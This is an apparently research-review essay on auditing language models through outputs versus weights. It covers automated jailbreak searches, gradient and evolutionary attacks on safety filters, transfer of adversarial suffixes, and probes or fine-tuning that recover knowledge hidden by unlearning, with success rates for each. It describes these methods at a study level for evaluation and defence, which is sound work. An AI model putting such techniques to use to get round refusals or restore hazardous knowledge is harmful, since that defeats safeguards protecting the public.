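More than 500 people took part in an online contest, and on a selected set of scenarios they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for evolutionary search. A scenario counted as broken if any participant managed it, so an audit team of five people with a week to work should not expect the same result.

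Automated testers had improved by July 2026. On scenarios from a 2025 contest, OpenAI's GPT-Red had a much higher average success rate against GPT-5.1 than the human contestants. It queried the target repeatedly, without gradients, though in training it often received the target's token probabilities as well as its text. Wallace and colleagues say people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train it as it used on reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. Few outside auditors could afford that, so a developer that wants them to rely on outputs may have to lend them such a tool.

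Attackers trained this way can also become repetitive. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker in three runs and found that its prompts for a given goal retained only 61% to 63% of their original variety, even as its success rate kept rising. A tool that keeps finding the same weakness could mislead an auditor who wants to know how many a model has. OpenAI's team saw a similar loss of variety when they trained against a single model, and reduced it by training against several at once.

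Gradient search has improved too, so the comparisons from 2025 may underrate it. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents rewrote existing gradient methods and tested the new versions without human help. The best earlier method got 48% of held-out requests about weapons of mass destruction past an OpenAI safety filter with public weights, and the agents' best method got 80% past it. Against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, the success rates were 82% and 100%. Nasr and colleagues' 96% against Meta SecAlign came from a different test, so comparing it with these rates doesn't show which approach is now ahead.

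### Unlearned and erased models without the weights

Most of these tests concern refusals and prompt injections, where the model can certainly produce the unwanted output. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) applied evolutionary search to unlearned language models. The search tried up to 4,220 prompts for each question, and a question counted as a success if any prompt brought out the answer. The table gives some results, first for questions about invented authors and then for 100 questions from WMDP-Bio.

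| Test and unlearning method | Original question | 1,000 sampled answers | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, SimNPO | 2.0% | 45.3% | 60.0% |
| Authors, NPO | 4.8% | 18.8% | 36.3% |
| Authors, RMU | 0.3% | 1.8% | 16.5% |
| WMDP-Bio, trained to answer "I don't know" | 32% | 66% | 93% |
| WMDP-Bio, NPO | 25% | 44% | 60% |
| WMDP-Bio, SimNPO | 22% | 26% | 33% |

Adapting the prompt clearly helps more than asking repeatedly, especially with RMU. But these numbers are weak evidence that the knowledge remained. The model writing the prompts saw the correct answer and could hint at it in the prompt. On a four-option question, a prompt only has to push the model toward the right letter, and the search had thousands of tries. The WMDP-Bio runs also used the probabilities of the options, which many services don't reveal. Running the same search on a model that never learned the material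 would show how much of the 93% comes from the search.

Another output-based test avoids the problem by looking for the prompts a model was trained to forget instead of the answers. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes a search that finds these prompts using only the model's text replies and data it was supposed to retain. The search ranks candidate prompts by how strongly the model refuses them. A model that had never learned the material should not refuse the forgotten prompts unusually strongly. If an auditor can identify them from the replies, the unlearned model behaves differently from a retrained one and so fails the definition of deletion. This does not show that the model still contains the answers.

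In older tests of image models, searches that use gradients succeeded more often. On a Stable Diffusion model with Van Gogh's style erased by ESD, *R.A.C.E* (2024) reports success rates of 4% and 0% for two black-box searches and 26% and 36% for two white-box ones. For nudity erased with RECE, *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports 13.4% for the black-box search Ring-A-Bell and 65.5% for the white-box search UnlearnDiffAtk. Part of that second gap exists because UnlearnDiffAtk's rate includes prompts that work without a search. A low rate for one black-box search is also weak evidence about what others would find, since Zhang and colleagues produced nudity on 58% of prompts against ESD with random tokens, which need no gradients.

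*DiffZOO* (2024) tries to make up for the missing gradient by estimating it from queries. In its textbook form, such an estimate compares the score $f$ at a point $x$ with the score a small step $\mu$ away in a random direction $u$:

$$\nabla f(x) \approx \frac{f(x + \mu u) - f(x)}{\mu}\,u .$$

Two queries give information about only one direction, so the search needs many queries. In a more recent approach, language models choose the method. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, had agents read earlier research, propose tests, run them and learn from the results. The agents found 4.3% more failures than the best competing method. However, they had a copy of the erased model, so an auditor who can only query a model through an online service might find fewer.

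### Searching on a substitute model

An auditor can also run a gradient search on an open model and try the resulting prompts on the closed one. If a prompt works there, the finding is as strong as any other black-box result, because the auditor has seen the closed system produce the output, but the auditor learns little from a failure. The search has to produce prompts a user could enter, so the auditor can't use soft prompts, which rarely transfer between models anyway.

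How well a gibberish suffix transfers to another model depends heavily on how closely the two models are related. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimized suffixes with GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and kept the tasks on which they had worked. Suffixes made for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B and 1.9% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Suffixes designed to work across tasks did better on Gemini but reached only 7.7%.

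Readable prompts seem to transfer better between models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that conversations evolved on an open model worked at high rates, without adaptation, on closed frontier models from other developers. Altered images also transfer. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used several public versions of CLIP to make images that misled commercial models. For image generators, a single component can stand in for the target model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes searches that use only an open text encoder.

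None of these results involve unlearned language models, and substitute models will probably help less there. Many chat models have learned to refuse in similar ways, so a prompt that gets past one may get past another. But RMU's reaction to hazardous phrases comes from a change made to one particular model, and an ordinary open model doesn't have that reaction for the search to work around.

### Which deployments the argument covers

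The case for auditing from outputs is strongest when users can reach the model only through a service the developer controls, because attackers then have the same kind of access as the auditor, though there are many more of them and they have more time. The auditor still has to test every route to the model, since business customers may get it without the consumer app's filters, and repeat the tests when the model, the system prompt or a filter changes. The case is weaker if the weights leak or the developer publishes them, as some do. Tests through the developer's interface then no longer show what people can do with the model, because anyone with a copy can remove the filters, fine-tune it or search it with gradients.

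If the developer sells fine-tuning, auditors can fine-tune the model through the same service as customers and examine its outputs without needing a copy of the weights. If the weights are public, auditors can download them without negotiating access.

Theft is the difficult case because a developer can't repair a stolen copy the way it can update its own service, and the thief can do everything a white-box auditor could. Someone who relies on an output audit of a closed model therefore also needs evidence that the developer guards the weights well, which querying the model can't provide.

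## Whether information inside a model counts as a remaining behavior

A model's activations can carry information that no known input makes it output, and researchers disagree about whether to count that information as deleted. *Suppression or Deletion* counts a class of images as deleted only when its representations are gone from every layer of the network. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) instead define success as matching the outputs of a model retrained without the material. The same model can meet one definition and fail the other. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that an unlearned classifier can give the same answer as a retrained one on every picture in the training data and still differ from it internally.

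### What probes find

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something about a model's input from a weighted sum of the model's activations. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), people who study how networks lose old skills use the term "shallow forgetting" when a network's outputs no longer solve a task but a probe still can.

In *One-Point Contraction*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025) found shallow forgetting in all 14 established unlearning methods they tested on image classifiers. The models no longer gave the forgotten pictures their old labels, but the activations just before the output still clustered by those labels. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the unlearned model's activations to the original model's. With this map, accuracy on the forgotten pictures came within 5% to 15% of the original model's. The map can't have stored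 the labels of the forgotten pictures, because it was fitted only on pictures outside the forget set.

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) explains how a classifier can fail to recognize a forgotten class when its activations are nearly intact. The classifier's last step compares the activations with one stored vector per class, so turning the forgotten class's vector away from them is enough to stop the label from appearing. Fine-tuning only that last step, which leaves the activations unchanged, produced models that seemed to have forgotten the class.

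A probe's score has to be compared with a control, because a network that can tell cats from deer will also partly separate birds from other classes, even if it has never seen a bird. Yong and colleagues trained a linear probe on a model retrained without one class, and the probe recognized that class 45.1% of the time, compared with 98.2% in the original model. Only a score well above 45% would suggest that information about the class remained after suppression.

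Clustering distinguishes the models more clearly. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports a score for how compact and separate the forgotten class is, out of a maximum of 1. The score was about 0.6 to 0.7 both before and after unlearning. It was close to zero in a model retrained without the class, and general skill at recognizing pictures can't explain that difference.

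*Suppression is not Deletion* applies probes to models that write code. Its test suite, CodeUnlearn-Bench, checks whether unlearning removes outdated ways of calling software libraries. After each of four unlearning methods, linear probes could distinguish outdated from current usage as well as they could in the base model. This is weak evidence that unlearning failed, since a model could use that distinction to reliably avoid outdated calls. A small amount of fine-tuning also brought the outdated calls back, in two model families and for two libraries. This is stronger evidence of failure, unless the fine-tuning examples taught the calls again.

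### Putting the old features back

*Suppression or Deletion* also tests the effect of changing a model's activations. Like SAeUron, it uses a sparse autoencoder to break activations down into features. The researchers took an image classifier pretrained on a very large image collection, fine-tuned it on ten classes, and made it forget one of them, birds, using twelve methods. They identified 20 features that respond to birds. Switching these off in the original model cut its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points and barely affected the other classes.

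For each picture, they then moved every bird feature $j$ in the unlearned model toward its value in the original:

$$\hat h_j = h_j^{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\,\big(h_j^{\text{original}} - h_j^{\text{unlearned}}\big).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ would copy the original value. The researchers used $\alpha = 10$, which overshoots the original by nine times the difference. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class for some of the methods when the change is made at layer 10. The last two columns are for a second set of pictures, in which the forgotten class was gas pumps.

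| Method | Birds | Birds, restored | Gas pumps | Gas pumps, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on random labels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| SalUn (changes the weights most tied to the class) | 0% | 96.3% | 0% | 100% |
| SSD (shrinks such weights) | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0% | 38.6% |
| EU-K (resets some layers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining the pretrained model without the class | 0% | 99.4% | 0% | 99.0% |

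*Suppression or Deletion* concludes that most methods only suppress, but the last row casts doubt on that conclusion. The researchers attribute that result to features left over from pretraining, which is plausible, because the retrained model started from a network that had already learned to recognize many things. But it never saw a picture labeled "bird" during retraining, so it can't have retained a link from bird features to that label. The amplified features seem to have forced the answer, perhaps by making all the other labels less likely. If the procedure can produce a label that a model never learned to give, then restoring that label in an unlearned model doesn't show that unlearning failed.

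The zero for EU-K is also ambiguous, because the reset and retrained layers may no longer respond to the old features even if earlier layers still compute them.

Experiments on language models avoid part of this problem when the change that restores the answers carries no information about the forgotten facts. The unlearning method LUNAR trains one weight matrix in one layer so that the model answers "I don't know" to questions on a forgotten topic. In a test with facts from invented contracts, an unlearned Llama 2 got about 5% of the forgotten questions right. The difference between its average activations on questions it declined and on questions it answered gave a direction at each layer, and this difference was by far the largest at the layer LUNAR had modified. Removing part of the direction from that layer raised the score to 45% without using the original weights. A direction computed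 from both the original and the unlearned weights restored every answer. As with RMU, one direction is too small to hold the answers, so the facts must still have been in the model.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar recovery, with even less overlap between the data used to undo the unlearning and the facts recovered. The researchers made a second model forget a different group of invented authors and calculated how this changed its activations. They used that change to undo the unlearning in the first model, which brought back facts about the group it had forgotten. These recoveries show that the model's own later layers can turn information in the activations into answers, while a probe shows only that the information can be read from outside. They don't show that a prompt could also bring the facts back.

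### Measuring how tightly a concept clusters

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a test that needs neither an attack nor the original model. They take a question about Harry Potter at Hogwarts and write a second version about "Alex Ryden" at "Crystal Academy". For each such pair, they subtract the activations for the disguised question $a_i$ from those for the real one $q_i$:

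$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i).$$

The subtraction should cancel grammar and phrasing and leave whatever the model associates with the real names. If the model knows the subject, the differences should point in similar directions, and if it doesn't, they should scatter. To measure this, the researchers divide the questions into ten groups, calculate the average direction $\hat d_b$ of each group, scaled to length 1, and average the squared distance over all pairs of groups:

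$$\text{scatter} = \text{mean}_{b \ne b'}\,\lVert \hat d_b - \hat d_{b'} \rVert_2^2 = 2 - 2\,\bar c ,$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cosine between group directions. The scatter is 0 if all groups point the same way and 2 if they are unrelated. A separate measure of spread looks at individual vectors. If $p_k$ is the share of their total squared length that lies along the $k$-th principal direction, the spread is $S_2 = -\log_2 \sum_k p_k^2$, which grows as the vectors occupy more directions.

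In ten language models, scatter was lower for 96 Harry Potter questions than for 100 questions about invented authors, by an average of 1.2 at the layer that separated the two sets best. But the two sets also differ in ways unrelated to whether the models know the material. The Harry Potter questions share one fictional world and a small cast, while the others were sampled at random from questions about 200 authors. Differences between real and disguised questions would probably scatter more for 200 people than for one story, even in a model that knew all of them. Questions about a single invented author would be a better comparison.

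Peleg and colleagues then tested whether the geometry predicts how easily forgotten knowledge returns. They applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects (Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare), which gave 44 to 45 usable runs. They attacked each unlearned model in four ways:

- putting five example questions with answers in the prompt
- running GCG for 500 steps to find a 20-token suffix
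- steering, which adds the difference between a real and a disguised question to the activations
- membership inference, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to a text to guess whether the text was in its training data

The table gives rank correlations between the geometry and the success of each attack. A positive number means that attacks worked better on models with more scattered activations. Only the numbers in bold remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

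| Measure | Examples in prompt | GCG | Steering | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter between groups | **−0.51** | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| Spread of the differences | −0.22 | +0.22 | **+0.48** | +0.20 |
| Spread of the raw activations | +0.05 | **+0.45** | +0.27 | +0.29 |

Peleg and colleagues suggest a reason for the change of sign. When the prompt contains examples, the model has to produce the answer through its normal processing, which may require one coherent direction for the concept, so a scattered representation would make this harder. GCG and steering search or alter the activations more directly, and a more dispersed representation may give them more directions to use. Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred this from the correlations and haven't tested it.

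There are reasons to doubt the explanation. The three significant correlations come from three different measures, and the one for GCG uses raw activations, without subtracting the disguised question. A layer-by-layer analysis of 11 runs also found a strong correlation for GCG, but with the opposite sign, with more scatter at layer 29 going with less recovery (−0.85). The GCG scores also look unreliable. All three unmodified models score 0% on all three subjects, although they know the material, while scores after unlearning reach as high as 100%. Each score rests on five questions, and the search targeted the beginning of the correct answer, so the suffix could contain part of that answer.

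Only the correlation for examples in the prompt stays significant in the 26 to 27 runs where unlearning met the researchers' standard, which required the model to stop reproducing the forgotten text but keep most of its performance on other questions. But there was little recovery to predict, since the examples never added more than two right answers out of 25 in any of the 44 unlearned models with full results.

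Geometry and behavior conflict most sharply after unlearning with gradient ascent. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, scatter for Harry Potter fell from 0.53 to 0.28, which would suggest better knowledge of the subject. But prompt examples, GCG and steering recovered nothing, and the model still passed the check on other questions. Peleg and colleagues call intact geometry "a strong signal that adversarial recovery will succeed", but recovery failed here. The attacks may have been too weak, or the model may have kept an orderly representation of the names without the associated facts.

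### Where probes and prompts disagree

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show mathematically how information can be readable inside a model but absent from its output. A language model turns its last hidden state $h$ into token probabilities by computing $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$. Suppose that $s$ encodes the forgotten fact along a direction $v$ for which $Wv = \lambda \mathbf{1}$, so that moving along $v$ raises the score of every token equally. Then

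$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W(h + s v) + b\big) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Wh + b + s\lambda \mathbf{1}\big) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

A probe can read $s$ from the hidden state, but the next token doesn't depend on $s$. Reisizadeh and colleagues present this as proof that clean outputs don't show that information has been erased. It also supports the view that such information isn't a remaining behavior, because the last hidden state affects the text only through $W$, so if the fact is present only along $v$, no prompt can bring it out. Such a model would pass a behavioral test of deletion but fail a test based on probes.

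In real models, probes can also miss information, as linear probes did with the RMU model. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a more powerful probe, a complete output layer that writes whole answers, on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the rest. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score of the methods they compared, but it was substantially more vulnerable to this probe than the others were. However, some of such a large probe's output may come from its own training.

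A developer can also train a model to defeat a particular probe. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a probe that detects whether a small model has memorized a sentence. The probe still had a perfect score of 1.000 after each of five published unlearning methods. The paper's own method removes the signal by constraining the single number that the probe reads at each layer, and it is designed so that the rest of the activations need not change. That may be useful for privacy, but an auditor who relied on the same probe would learn very little from a clean result.

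PARS, the unlearning method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, trains against probes at several layers at once. On questions about invented authors, its leakage score over 64 sampled answers was 73.7, compared with 84.3 before unlearning, so ordinary sampling brought out nearly as much as before. Some of this leakage must be luck, because RMU, another unlearning method, scored 96.7, higher than the model before unlearning.

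Probes are still useful. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) found that the information shared by a model's activations before and after unlearning correlates with how vulnerable the model is to attacks that reconstruct forgotten data. A positive probe result is therefore a good reason to search harder for an input that recovers the material, though it isn't a substitute for finding one.

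### When suppression is enough

Ren and colleagues find that there is currently no theory that guarantees the removal of knowledge from a large language model and no conclusive way to verify it, because training spreads knowledge across millions or billions of parameters in ways that are hard to trace. They argue that suppression may be enough for many commercial uses if the model no longer reproduces the material under expected conditions, and that developers can even prefer it. They still want removal to remain a central research goal.

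Their argument works best for a hosted service, where information that no input brings out can't reach users. But "expected conditions" has to include determined attackers, since they will target a hosted model.

Ren and colleagues cite filtering harmful knowledge as a case where suppression may be enough. But it isn't enough when the knowledge is dangerous and the model's weights are public, because anyone can tamper with the model. Recoveries that need only the unlearned model, such as the 45% against LUNAR, matter most here. Jung and colleagues' linear map and the feature copying in *Suppression or Deletion* require the original model, and someone who has the original doesn't need to recover the knowledge from the unlearned one.

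Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation lets people demand erasure of their personal data, for instance when they withdraw consent. Ren and colleagues note that such laws may require strong guarantees of removal. A low rate of leaks to users wouldn't provide such a guarantee. But requiring that a probe decode nothing about the person would also be the wrong test, because a probe can recognize a class of pictures that the model never saw, and might likewise predict a person's details from what the model learned about other people.

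Removing every trace of forgotten data can create a new trace. Jung and colleagues designed an unlearning method that pushes the activations for all forgotten pictures toward zero, and it was the only method in their comparison that withstood the linear map. They deliberately did not try to imitate a retrained model, which would treat a forgotten picture much like any other unfamiliar picture. A model that responds to a picture with almost no activation may reveal that somebody asked for the picture to be deleted.

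## Whether searches with internal access predict failures under ordinary prompts

Users of a closed service can type prompts, but they can't insert vectors or change weights. If an auditor fine-tunes the model and hazardous knowledge returns, the result matters for the service only if it is a guide to what prompts can bring out. Let $I(m)$ be the highest score that any typed prompt can get from model $m$ on a test of the suppressed material, and $T(m)$ the score after some kind of tampering. Tampering bounds prompt failures if

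$$I(m) \le T(m) \quad \text{for every model } m,$$

and it predicts them if models with a higher $T(m)$ also tend to have a higher $I(m)$. Neither property implies the other. An attack that fully restores every model gives a valid bound but can't rank the models. An attack that always recovers half as much as the best prompt would rank them perfectly and would not be a bound.

Researchers can only estimate $I(m)$ from the best result of a few prompt searches. Even if tampering scores higher than those searches on every model in a study, an untried prompt could still exceed the bound.

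### Eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models

Che and colleagues tested both properties in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They were inspired by the engineering rule that a structure should withstand heavier loads than it will meet in use. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology, and saved eight checkpoints (copies of the model at successive points in training) per method. For one of the methods, they added a ninth model that its developers had already released, for a total of 65.

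Five attacks worked through the prompt. Two used gradients, GCG and its predecessor AutoPrompt. Two searched without them, and the last was a hand-written text that presented the questions as an answer key checked by experts. Six attacks tampered with the model:

- optimized changes to the embeddings
- optimized changes to the activations at layer 5
- pruning 15% of the weights
- "benign" fine-tuning on Wikipedia text
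- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers
- fine-tuning on biology papers with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights

The researchers designed each attack to work on any question, so that a higher WMDP-Bio score would reflect recovered knowledge rather than answers forced one question at a time. Little of the recovery probably came from new knowledge learned during fine-tuning, since a single training step on 64 non-hazardous biology texts raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

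There seems to be strong evidence that the success of fine-tuning attacks bounds the success of prompt attacks. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that the researchers working on the defenses could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

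The best predictors were different attacks from those that gave this bound. Success with the prompt attacks correlated with success with pruning, benign fine-tuning, and attacks that change embeddings or activations. Correlations with the institute's attack were weaker, and only those for pruning and benign fine-tuning were clear. When the researchers clustered all eleven attacks by their results, pruning and benign fine-tuning also grouped with the gradient-free prompt searches. One possible reason is that mild damage to the weights and a well-chosen prompt both undo only the shallowest suppression, while fine-tuning on biology also undoes deeper suppression.

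Che and colleagues also asked how many separate kinds of robustness the eleven attacks measure. They put the score gains in a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack, and gave more weight to models that had unlearned well. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds a few combined scores that reproduce most of a table. Three components explained 89% of the variation, so a model's resistance to some attacks helps predict its resistance to others. This is partly expected, because the prompt attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97 and so amounted to little more than one measurement.

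The most direct test used linear regression to estimate the success of the worst prompt attack from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between estimate and result was 0.77 when all four worked through the prompt and 0.83 when the set could include tampering. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, rose from about 59% to 69%. The researchers scored each regression on an unlearning method it had not been fitted on, as an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have to.

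That gain is probably somewhat inflated, because each figure comes from the best-performing set of four attacks. Six prompt attacks, counting the institute's, can form 15 such sets. Adding six tampering attacks makes 495 sets, including the original 15, so the second figure could not have been lower. However, Che and colleagues point out that GCG and AutoPrompt, the two strongest prompt attacks, correlate at 0.88, which makes either one unusually easy to predict from the other. A truly new attack might resemble the known ones less, so tampering could add more. When Che and colleagues predicted average success instead of the worst case, tampering brought no consistent improvement.

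### When prompts recover almost nothing

The bound holds on nearly all the models partly because it is so loose. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for each method's best checkpoint and a rating of the model's conversation from 0 to 1.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
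| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

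For five of the eight methods, the best prompt attack added no more than two points. A test of about 1,200 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points at these scores, so gains this small are hard to distinguish from chance. The same attacks added five points to the original model, which had no suppressed knowledge to recover. But tampering restored most of the lost score for four of those five methods. Representation rerouting trains the model to turn its activations on hazardous text away from their original direction. The score of the model trained this way rose from 26% to 28% with the best prompt and to 66% with tampering.

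This result complicates the case for input search. The knowledge was clearly in the model, but searches guided by the model's gradients failed to bring it out. An auditor who used the weights only to look for prompts would have reported almost the same number as an auditor without the weights. Most of the benefit of access in these tests came from being able to change the model.

The prompt searches may have been too weak. GCG ran for only 10 to 50 steps, whereas Africa and Holmes ran it for 250. The best prompt attack in the table recovered 18% of what RMU had removed, but Łucki and colleagues recovered about 70% from a different model by changing the search's loss. Tampering also recovered 70%, so on this rough comparison a better prompt search would have roughly matched the bound. Circuit Breakers, a version of representation rerouting that trains refusals, failed every time against prompts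 that Nasr and colleagues found by reinforcement learning. But it is also possible that no prompt of reasonable length undoes some of these methods. In that case the 66% figure greatly overstates what a customer could do, although it still describes what someone who stole the weights could do.

The table also shows that a bound can be of little use for ranking methods. Gradient difference has the lowest score under prompts but the second-highest under tampering. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between those two columns is about −0.16, which for so few cases amounts to no relation. The tampering column therefore wouldn't help someone choose the method least likely to leak to users.

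Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a user would get from the model, as in the earlier tests of RMU. The model treated with gradient difference scored 67% after tampering, but it had struggled to write fluent text even before that.

### TAR and the limits of a bound

Only TAR kept the tampering score low. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed it to survive fine-tuning by people who download the weights. It begins with an ordinary unlearned model and then trains against simulated attackers:

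$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{resist}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{keep}}(\theta).$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after an attacker fine-tunes it for 64 steps. $L_{\text{resist}}$ is low if the attacked model is still maximally uncertain about hazardous text, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ penalizes changes on other material. The choice of $L_{\text{resist}}$ mattered a lot. When the developers tried to maximize the attacker's loss, the model learned to raise it sharply during the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker then recovered. Rewarding uncertainty instead blocked the attack throughout.

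Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, a TAR model averaged 35.2% on the biology questions, compared with 64.9% for RMU. TAR lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. Che and colleagues found much greater damage to conversation, where the TAR model scored 0.12 and the original model 0.78, and they considered TAR's resistance unremarkable for that reason. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, came to a similar conclusion about a version of TAR that protects refusals. It lowered the worst harmfulness score after tampering by 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on a hard general-knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

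An auditor of a closed service wants a low upper bound on what prompts can elicit, but TAR's 36% might not have been one even if TAR had kept the model useful. Training against one attack can make results from that attack a poor guide to others. A fine-tuning score works as a bound only because fine-tuning is usually the stronger attack, and TAR weakens fine-tuning specifically. Tamirisa and colleagues say they did not consider attacks through the prompt. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got harmful answers from models hardened against fine-tuning, including TAR, without any fine-tuning, for example by removing one direction from the activations.

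The bound can also fail in refusal-trained models without any such defense. Che and colleagues repeated their experiment on nine versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with everything. On the eight, fine-tuning again did better than the five prompt attacks, but it generally did not exceed Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. The tampering attacks acted only on single requests, but their success still correlated with Cascade's, so tampering predicted failures under Cascade without bounding them. For the five prompt attacks, tampering gave a bound but showed no clear correlation, though nine models are too few to show much.

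*TamperBench* shows the opposite problem, a bound that varies too little between models to be informative. Hossain and colleagues ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open models, including five with added defenses, and tuned each attack separately for each model. Each model's worst harmfulness score was above 0.74. Among undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters, the worst scores ranged only from 0.86 to 0.90. These scores should worry anyone who publishes weights, but a customer of a closed service can't use them to judge which of these models is hardest to trick with a prompt.

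### Why attacks on representations can mislead

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that success with internal access carries over to prompts. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) seeks to explain why only some attacks work on models they were not designed for. It distinguishes attacks on data, such as a typed prompt, from attacks on representations, such as a soft prompt.

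Their simplest case has two networks that give the same output for every input. The first turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second uses transformed versions of both parts, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $Q^{\top} w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The transformations cancel:

$$(Q^{\top} w) \cdot (Q^{-1} \phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

Any change to $x$ therefore has the same effect on both networks. But if an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation, the first output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on the first network has an average effect of zero on the second. The typical size of its effect on the second is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times its effect on the first, or 1.2% with 4,096 dimensions.

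The same algebra also matters for audits of a single model. Suppose an auditor may add any $\delta$ up to length $\varepsilon$, the kind of limit Che and colleagues put on their changes to embeddings and activations. The largest possible change is $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert$ in the first network and $\varepsilon \lVert Q^{\top} w \rVert$ in the second. These are equal if $Q$ is a rotation, but a $Q$ that stretches some directions can make one many times larger than the other. Two models can thus behave identically under every prompt and get very different scores for robustness to internal attacks. Whether such scores track prompt failures therefore depends on the particular models, and researchers have to check it for each family.

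Gupta and colleagues tested their distinction on eight language models from different developers, grouped by embedding size so that vectors from one would fit another. They optimized a soft prompt of 80 vectors on one model to get compliance with harmful requests, then tried it on the others in its group, where it almost never worked. Next, they fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies along the way, giving 13 models in all. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these models, often working as well as they did on the model they were optimized on. The average cosine similarity between two models' representations of the same text was above 0.9 for the related models and below 0.05 for the independent ones. Results varied a good deal between random seeds, which Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation.

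This doesn't refute the correlations among the 65 checkpoints, because Che and colleagues ran each tampering attack afresh on each model rather than moving vectors between models. But it does make their choice of models look more important. All 65 descend from one Llama model, as the 13 did, and probably share much of its internal geometry. A regression that holds among such similar models might fail on a model from another developer. The 65 checkpoints also aren't independent cases, since eight checkpoints from one training run resemble each other. Che and colleagues acknowledge both problems and decline to treat their p-values as formal tests.

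Most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio were also poor predictors of how the models did on the UK AI Security Institute's own test of dangerous biology, after the researchers accounted for the 0.64 correlation between scores on the two tests. Pruning and benign fine-tuning were again the exceptions.

### Predicting from plain requests

For refusals, there is evidence from several model families. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 33 open models with a combination of six prompt attacks, which tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. They then compared three low-compute tests to see which best predicted the outcome. The tests were a search over embeddings, which needs the weights; prefilling, which writes the first words of a compliant reply for the model; and sending the request unchanged and counting how often the model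 complied.

The embedding search predicted failures under typed prompts, so the relationship isn't confined to one Llama model. But plain requests ranked the models better. Across families, their rank correlation with the full set of attacks was 0.94, while the other two tests reached no more than 0.90. Embedding search worked better with fewer than 50 requests, because a robust model may refuse all the plain ones and score exactly zero. It also estimated the actual success rate more accurately. It took about five seconds per request, compared with one second for a plain request and 29 minutes for the six attacks.

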